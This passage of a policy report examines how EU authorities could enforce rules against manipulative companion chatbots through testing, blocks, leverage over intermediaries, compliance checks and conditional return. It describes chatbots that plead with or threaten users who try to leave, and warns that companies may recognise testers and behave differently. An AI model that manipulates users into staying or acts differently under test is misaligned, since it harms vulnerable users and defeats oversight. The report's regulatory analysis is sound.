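A wrong benefits decision at least produces a letter, whereas a companion chatbot tailors its pleas to each user and shows them only on that user's phone. Goutbeek argues that enforcing the existing EU rules will be nearly impossible unless someone systematically monitors products for manipulative and addictive design.

Short tests will miss some dangerous responses. Goutbeek cites an experiment by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. They obtained advice on self-harm within two minutes, but a detailed suicide plan and note only after 65 minutes. An inspector who stopped after ten minutes would have missed the plan and note.

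Regular independent testing is probably the best available way to enforce rules on a system with millions of users. Goutbeek proposes a programme modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. Testers could hold long conversations with a chatbot as several kinds of simulated user, without reading anyone's private messages. Companies would soon train their chatbots to pass a published test, so the programme should keep some of its scripts secret and change them every year.

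Insiders and users can tell testers what to look for. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a national authority, which can then demand documents, data sets and source code. 高雅 (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three newer channels at EU level: one for the public, one for businesses that build on a general-purpose model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may matter most for manipulation, because employees, unlike users, know what their company's experiments found.

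### Too few authorities and too few staff

Every EU country had to name its AI authorities by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those entries were still awaiting final national adoption (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliamentary Research Service).

The list somewhat understated progress because it omitted Denmark, where a law had named the country's authorities the previous August. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted again on 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both required authorities, one for market surveillance and one to oversee certification bodies. Another 12, including France and Germany, had partly met the requirement. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither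 authority.

No later EU-wide count appears to exist, but some countries have probably made progress since June. *Single Point of Contact*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a German contact point that was missing from the Commission's spring list.

These gaps weaken EU-wide orders, because a country without a working authority has nobody to carry them out.

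Staffing is thin at EU level as well. The unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people when its powers began (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026)). The New York Times put the figure at about 40 in late September and reported that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement (cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026)). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 people by 2030 (AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026)). The unit is only part of the AI Office, and it focuses mainly on the safety of powerful models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, and its questions concerned security and loss of control (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)). There appears to be no published total for the staff or budgets of the national authorities, which supervise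 most companion apps.

How many people would the work take? In 2025 the analytics company Appfigures counted 337 companion apps that were earning money worldwide. If an authority ran 200 test goodbyes on each, as in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, it would collect:

337 × 200 = 67,400 replies

At a minute per reply, one person could classify the replies in about 1,120 hours, or 28 working weeks. Adding a second reader would bring the total to a little over a year of one person's work. A single country could therefore screen the entire market for one kind of plea in one language. Long conversations would take more time, though software can conduct most of them.

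Restricting or withdrawing an AI system becomes expensive when the authority has to prove harm, hear the company and defend its order in court. Authorities could save a lot of money by sharing one set of test results and dividing the cases among themselves. Companies could fund this work, as the largest platforms already pay for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act. A similar fee under the AI Act would need new legislation.

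### Providers with nothing to seize

Clearview AI, a US company that built a face-recognition service from photographs on the internet, shows what happens when a company ignores European regulators. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed penalties on it that add up to:

20 + 20 + 25.2 + 30.5 = EUR 95.7 million

Clearview has no office in the EU, disputes that EU law applies to it, and does not appear to have paid its fines. The Dutch authority responded by examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable and by warning Dutch organisations that they would break the law by using the service. The warning is worth copying where the customers are businesses or public bodies within the regulator's jurisdiction, but it would do nothing about a companion app whose customers are individuals at home.

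The AI Act only partly helps authorities reach foreign providers. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU if they supply high-risk systems or, with an exception for some open-source models, general-purpose models. A foreign company doesn't have to appoint one if its companion app is not high-risk and runs on another company's model. Extending the duty to companion services above a certain size would give authorities someone to serve with an order, though that representative might not be able to pay a fine.

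Authorities can also ask a provider to block users in their territory. Courts disagree about whether authorities may demand action beyond it. Perez contrasts a 2017 Canadian ruling that upheld an order to remove search results worldwide with a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal under data-protection law. A US court refused to enforce the Canadian order, so a worldwide order may achieve little more than a national one if the company's home courts reject it. For a chatbot, a careful authority would normally limit the order to its own territory and focus on making the block work.

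### Italy's block and the tools for getting round it

Researchers have closely studied one national block, the four weeks in 2023 when OpenAI kept Italian users out of ChatGPT. The case is dated, because far more people now use chatbots and for more things, but it remains the best natural experiment on evasion.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using a sample of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Over the same days, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user seem to be in another country, rose sharply. The use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entrances to a network that hides people's locations, also rose sharply and remained elevated.

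The fall in output is less certain than the evasion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did fewer routine tasks. It also found a sudden jump in evasion. Because some Italians in the sample were still using ChatGPT, it treats its estimates as a lower bound. *Beyond Code* (2025) restricts its analysis to the first week of the block for the same reason.

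None of these studies measured how many people bypassed the block. Searches for "VPN" show interest in bypassing it but not whether people succeeded, and Tor users are a small and unusual group. Companion chatbot users might also find evasion easier than programmers did, because they mostly use their own phones, while *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* notes that many employers forbid VPNs on work devices.

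A cooperative provider can make evasion harder than a network block can, because it often knows the country of a user's payment card, phone number and app-store account, none of which changes when the user turns on a VPN. An authority could require the provider to check at least one of these signals for existing accounts. The authority should not demand proof of identity from everyone, because that would burden millions of people to catch a few, much as strict age checks do.

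### Replacement apps and new names

Users who obey a block can still go elsewhere, as some did after the Chinese shutdowns. Suppose that after an order a share *e* of users evade it and keep the old product, and a share *m* move to another. If the new product does *r* times as much harm per user as the old one, the share of harm that the order prevents is:

1 − *e* − (*m* × *r*)

If 10% of users evade an order and 40% move to another app, the order prevents 50% of the harm when the new app is just as bad, and 70% when it is half as bad. If the new app is more than 2.25 times as bad, the order increases total harm. The authority should therefore audit the most likely replacements before it acts. Based on the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, a user who left PolyBuzz for Talkie would get about as many pleas to stay as before, while one who left for Flourish would get none.

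Nudification apps provide the best measurements of how such a market survives enforcement. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. A month later Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, still found 85 such sites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. The market survived, but nobody had made a comparable count before the lawsuit, so it may have shrunk.

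App stores had similar trouble. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 and later readmitted a couple in revised form. Advertisements for such apps also return after platforms block them. When Meta sued the company behind one nudification app in 2025, it said such businesses set up new web addresses to replace those it had blocked.

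The EU's ban on these apps is only days old, so it is too early to know whether banning the practice works better than removing individual apps by name. It ought to, because a renamed app is unlawful from its first day. For the same reason, an order against a companion app should describe the forbidden conduct and cover any successor that the same people control. The authority can then repeat its audit on the most downloaded companion apps a month later. New ones arrive quickly. Of the 337 that Appfigures counted a little over halfway through 2025, 128 had launched that year.

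### Copies and shared models

Copies of an open-weight model can stay in use after its developer withdraws it. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users uploaded a copy, and developers kept using it. In 2025 another sharing site, Civitai, banned models designed to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media soon found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

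Perez adds that further training a model can make the models derived from it hard to recognise, so an order naming one file may not cover a slightly altered version. There is also no known way to retrieve every copy.

An authority can still reduce the number of people a copy reaches. Running a good model at home takes suitable hardware and patience, and most people would rather use an app. An authority can order each app's operator to stop, and sharing sites can remove obvious re-uploads. The remaining private copies matter less when the risk is induced dependence than when it is, say, a model giving instructions for a weapon. Someone who runs a companion on a laptop can change its instructions, and no company profits from keeping that person using it. But the model may have learned to plead with users to stay, and nobody will be monitoring private copies for this.

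Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that when a model is licensed, nobody sees the whole supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, the company that adapts it is often smaller and less expert, and some risks appear only when their work is combined. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the business that uses the system and give the others duties that match their knowledge and control.

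In the hypothetical Ember case, the authority would issue an order against the companion's maker and send a copy to the company that licensed it the model. The licensor could then check whether other customers' products also threaten self-harm when users leave. If they do, the fault is probably in the model, and a single correction to it would also reach products the authority doesn't know about.

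### Leverage over intermediaries

When a provider ignores an authority, the authority can sometimes act through the few companies that control everyone else's access. Perez traces this approach to the Court of Justice's 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, which required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, so the person did not have to pursue every website. The drawback, Perez notes, is that a private company then has to weigh the competing interests.

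The EU's general market surveillance rules, which also apply to AI systems, let an authority order the removal of content about a product from a website or app if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. If that fails, the authority can require other online companies to restrict access to the site or app. Ember's threats might well meet this test, but the pleas to the 22-year-old student almost certainly would not.

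| Intermediary | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| App store | New downloads and updates for most phone users | Installed copies and websites |
| Payment firm | Subscriptions and purchases | Free services, advertising income and cryptocurrency |
| Cloud host | The whole service, in every country | A move to another host |
| Model provider | One customer's access to the model | A switch to a rival or open-weight model |

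App stores are the best place to begin with companion apps, because they can remove one app in one country without affecting others. Payment firms have more influence over a company's decisions than over its users. Civitai banned imitations of real people in the same month it lost its card processor. But pressure from payment firms can also lead companies to restrict far too much. In July 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones.

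Cloud hosts have the most power to stop a service, but they are the least able to do it precisely. Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 nudification sites, so two companies could have disrupted almost three-quarters of them. MrDeepFakes, the largest site for deepfake pornography, closed permanently in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. Perez wants emergency powers that apply to cloud hosts. These would suit a service that is urging people to kill themselves, but cutting off an AI companion also cuts off users in countries that have not objected to it, and may destroy conversations that users wanted to keep.

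Model providers are probably the most neglected of the four. They can cut off a single customer within hours, and they often have the technical skill to confirm a complaint first. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, whose talking teddy bear ran on an OpenAI model, after testers reported that the bear discussed sexual subjects. FoloToy halted sales, but the bear was back on the market within weeks. OpenAI based the suspension on its own terms of use. A regulator could ask a provider to suspend a customer, but if the request has no legal basis, the customer has nothing to appeal against.

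Critics of this approach worry that an official could get a lawful service removed by telephoning a payment firm or a host, without making an order. The danger is real, since an intermediary earns little from any one customer and so has little reason to refuse. The authority should therefore try the provider first, unless lives are at risk, and then choose the intermediary whose action would affect the fewest other people. It should put each demand in writing, with its legal basis and an end date, and send a copy to the provider so that the provider can challenge it in court.

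## Checking compliance and deciding on a return

Once an order is in force, the authority has to check whether the company has obeyed it. A tester can learn within a day whether a companion chatbot still pleads with users who say goodbye. But nobody outside the company can easily tell whether an engineer kept a copy of a model that the company had to destroy.

| Order | Usual check | What it shows | What it can miss |
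|---|---|---|---|
| Model deletion | The company's sworn statement | Who is answerable if the statement is false | Copies, and models derived from the deleted one |
| Feature ban | Conversations by test users | How the current version behaves | Behaviour that appears after months, or only with real users |
| Geoblock | Connection attempts from many places | Whether an ordinary user can get in | People who disguise their location |

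### Deleted models

The FTC's deletion orders relied on sworn statements because outsiders have little other evidence of deletion. Anyone with access can copy a model's parameters quickly, as Perez points out, and a retrained copy may be hard to recognise. The threat of a perjury charge gives the signatory a reason to be careful, but it does not reveal copies the signatory never knew about. A chatbot that has stopped answering is also weak evidence, because a company can close access to a model without destroying its parameters. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) draws this distinction.

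An authority can get better evidence than the statement by demanding a list of every copy and backup before the deletion, and then inspecting the storage accounts. It can also ask for the replacement's training records. If the old model took four months to train and its successor appeared after a week, the successor probably started from the old one. Perez expects that an agency with continuing supervision could develop the ability to make these checks, while a court that issues a single order may lack the access and expertise.

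Sometimes a company may keep its model if it removes the influence of the unlawful data, a process called unlearning. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes the auditor's task as testing whether the model behaves as if it had never seen the data or still carries traces of them. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) warns that general damage to a model can hide those traces without selectively removing them, so the auditor should also test how well the model handles the data it was allowed to keep.

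A regulator can do this better than an ordinary user because it may hold the versions from before and after the removal. But comparing them can reveal whose records the company removed. If those records are children's private chats, the regulator has to guard both versions carefully.

### Feature bans and geoblocks

Test users provide direct evidence of a banned feature, and the company can repeat the test if it disputes the result. The main danger is that the company recognises the testers and treats them differently. Volkswagen did this with software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions when it detected an official test. Testers should therefore use ordinary phones and payment cards, vary their scripts and keep some accounts for months.

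With access to logs, the authority can check the testers' results against real conversations. Suppose testers receive pleas to stay after 1% of their goodbyes, while users in a random sample of real conversations receive them after 12%. Either the test scripts do not resemble real use or the company is treating testers differently, and the authority should find out which.

Testers can check a geoblock by trying the app and the website from home broadband, mobile networks and public Wi-Fi in several regions, with new and old accounts. They should also try from just across the border, because a badly drawn block can cut off people the order doesn't cover. These tests are cheap, but they don't show how many people get in through a VPN. Regulators can make a rough estimate from logs. If 100,000 accounts with local payment cards were active before the block and 8,000 still are a month later, up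 to 8% are getting round it, although some of those users may be travelling abroad.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* notes that Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. That rule covers high-risk systems, which most companion chatbots are not, and a dispute can easily last longer, so the logs may be deleted before it ends. The order should therefore specify which logs the company must keep and for how long.

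An independent auditor can read the code, the chatbot's instructions and the logs under a duty of confidentiality, which may persuade a company to open files it would rather not hand to a government. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The company can pay for the audit, but the authority should choose the auditor and receive the report first.

### How Apple obeyed an order and defeated its purpose

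In September 2021 a US judge ordered Apple to stop prohibiting app developers from including buttons or links that send customers to other ways of paying. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had brought the case. Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's opinion, which describes what Apple did next.

From January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made within seven days of following one. On a $10 purchase, a developer paid Apple $3 if the customer bought inside the app. If the customer bought through a link, the developer paid Apple $2.70 plus more than 30 cents to process the payment, for a total above $3. Apple also limited each app to one link in a single place, with wording from one of five templates, and showed a warning to anyone who clicked. It had calculated how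 many customers would abandon the purchase along the way, and at what point links would lose developers more money than they saved. By May 2024, Apple had no evidence that any large developer was willing to accept these terms.

The judge found Apple in contempt in April 2025, more than 15 months after the injunction took effect. Internal documents were crucial because they showed that Apple had studied these effects before choosing its plan. In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the finding. It held that two of the restrictions broke the injunction's wording and that others broke the implicit command not to defeat the injunction. But it rejected the judge's complete ban on commissions. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Apple may charge for costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the links.

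The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for the case, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), lists argument for 11 January 2027. The court will consider whether a judge can punish a company for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't mention the conduct. Apple has a fair point that a company should know what an order forbids before a court punishes it. The US government takes neither side but also rejects the "spirit" standard, as AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026) reports. Epic replies that Apple's approach would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*).

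A companion company could do something similar. If an order forbids guilt-inducing messages after a goodbye, the company could hide the exit button or have the character send a sad notification ten minutes later. A better order would allow the chatbot to send one short farewell after a goodbye and to help in an emergency, but to do nothing else until the user returns. It would also require an exit button that works with one tap. Such an order is broad and precise, so it should survive whichever way the Supreme Court rules. The authority should also demand records of any tests the company ran when deciding how to comply.

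### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an audit finds that a companion chatbot answers 30% of goodbyes with manipulative replies, and the authority orders the company to bring this below 2%. After the company changes the chatbot, testers say goodbye 100 times and get no manipulative replies. This shows a large improvement, but not that the rate is below 2%. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the testers would still have a 13% chance of getting this result.

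The usual standard is a 95% upper bound, the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 100 clean conversations, the bound *u* is:

(1 − *u*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *u* ≈ 2.95%

To bring the bound down to 2%, the testers need *n* clean conversations:

0.98ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

So 149 are enough, or about 150 in round numbers.

| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
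|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Other methods give somewhat different answers. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* uses the stricter Wilson method, which gives a bound of about 11.35% for 30 clean runs. With it, the company would need 189 clean conversations to meet the 2% limit. The order should name the method in advance so nobody can choose one after seeing the results.

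A test of 150 conversations can also fail a company that has complied. If its chatbot's true rate of manipulative replies is 1%, it has only a 22% chance of a clean result. A larger test is fairer. If the authority tested 1,000 conversations and allowed up to 12 manipulative replies, a chatbot with a 1% rate would pass almost four times in five, while one with a 2% rate would pass less than one time in 20.

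The authority should not let a company keep retaking the test until it passes. A chatbot that manipulates in 2% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing the 150-conversation test once, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. After a failure, the company should have to show what it changed before it tries again.

An average can also hide a group that the chatbot still treats badly. If teenagers make up 5% of users and the chatbot manipulates them in 30% of their goodbyes, but manipulates nobody else, the overall rate is only 1.5%. The authority should test the chatbot separately for each group it is worried about, and in each main language.

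Finally, a clean result applies only to the version tested. A new model or a new line in the chatbot's instructions could bring the pleas back, so the test has to be repeated after every update. Repeating it need not take long. With one update a month and 150 conversations per test, one person could read the year's 1,800 conversations in 30 hours, at a minute each. If the company licenses its model from another firm, that firm's updates should trigger a test too.

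### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a much more complete procedure for deciding when a dangerous system can return to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes in which automated flight-control software played a part. It lifted the order 616 days later. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) sets out the steps in between.

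| Step | Boeing 737 MAX | What AI laws provide |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | An emergency order barred flights | Orders to stop a system in the EU, China, Vietnam and Korea |
| Investigation | The FAA and others identified seven safety issues | An evaluation in the EU and an investigation in Korea, both before the order |
| Fix | Boeing redesigned the software | Corrective action in the EU, China and Vietnam |
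| Validation | Software audits, flight tests and outside reviews | Reassessment in Vietnam and, after major changes, in China |
| Conditional return | Each aircraft needed repairs and checks before it flew | No complete procedure |

During validation, airline pilots tested how much work the new system gave them, and the authorities of Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the training. Experts who had not been involved in the original approval reviewed the repairs. Their independence mattered because the FAA had approved the first design. An authority that cleared a chatbot should likewise let someone else examine the repair.

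After the FAA lifted the order, airlines still had to meet conditions before returning the aircraft to service. FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) lists what each of the 72 US-registered aircraft needed, including new software, rewiring, a sensor test and a trial flight. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) adds that airlines had to train their pilots. Perez emphasises that the return depended on proof that the danger was gone, and that the FAA set no date for the return. The FAA lifted the order while Ethiopia's investigation of the second crash was still open.

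AI laws are weakest on the last two steps. None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey fully explains what evidence to preserve or when a system may resume operation. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, but this does not help with most companion chatbots. Fable 5 returned in stages through negotiation, not under a procedure that other companies could rely on.

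A company could fairly object that 20 months is a very long time for a chatbot, but most checks on a chatbot take far less time than rewiring an aircraft. Checking for dependence is the exception, because dependence may take months to reappear. Unlike an aircraft, a chatbot also changes every few weeks after its return. Both are reasons to prefer a gradual return with continued monitoring to a long wait followed by a full release.

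Ember, the hypothetical companion that threatened to harm itself when users left, could come back in this way. Once Ember had passed its tests, the authority could let 5,000 adult volunteers use it for three months, and stop the trial if the threats reappeared. The company should not reactivate old accounts or write to former users in the character's voice, because some of them will have got over the loss and a message from Ember could revive their grief.

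### Whether people have regained agency

A product can pass every test without restoring the agency people lost. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) shows a similar gap between compliance and a law's purpose in criminal prosecution. California requires prosecutors to make a charging decision from documents with certain clues to race blacked out. The researchers' software met the law's requirements on 96.7% of nearly 5,000 police reports. But the law doesn't cover every clue, and blacking out more of them removed 43.1% of the remaining predictive signal, so even perfect compliance would have fallen well short of the law's aim.

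For a companion chatbot, the authority can base its measures on the definition of agency. People should be able to judge their own use, so the authority can survey them on whether they spend the amount of time with the chatbot that they want to. They should have a real option to leave, so it can count how many of those who try to delete their accounts have left a week later. They should also be able to act on their choices, so it can check whether those who planned to cut down have done so after a month.

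The authority also needs these figures from before the order. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people who tried to leave before the order were gone a week later, compared with 780 of 1,000 after the repair. The rise of 18 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but publicity about the order might account for part of it. Where a short delay is safe, removing the pleas from a random half of users first would show how much of the rise was due to their removal.

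Two convenient measures, total hours of use and user satisfaction, can mislead. Hours may fall because people have moved to a worse app, so the authority should follow a sample of people and not just their accounts. Hours may also stay high because some users freely choose to spend them that way. Satisfaction is also unreliable, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations.

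In a benefits office, the equivalent test is whether officers can decide a sample of claims correctly without seeing the software's score, and whether an applicant can reach someone who can change the result. An office could fail both parts of this test even if its software passed inspection.

If a company has changed its product as the order required but people have not regained control, the authority should not punish the company. The order may have targeted the wrong feature, in which case the authority should amend it. Or the dependence may have outlasted the design that caused it, in which case those users will need help from people more than they need another change to the chatbot.
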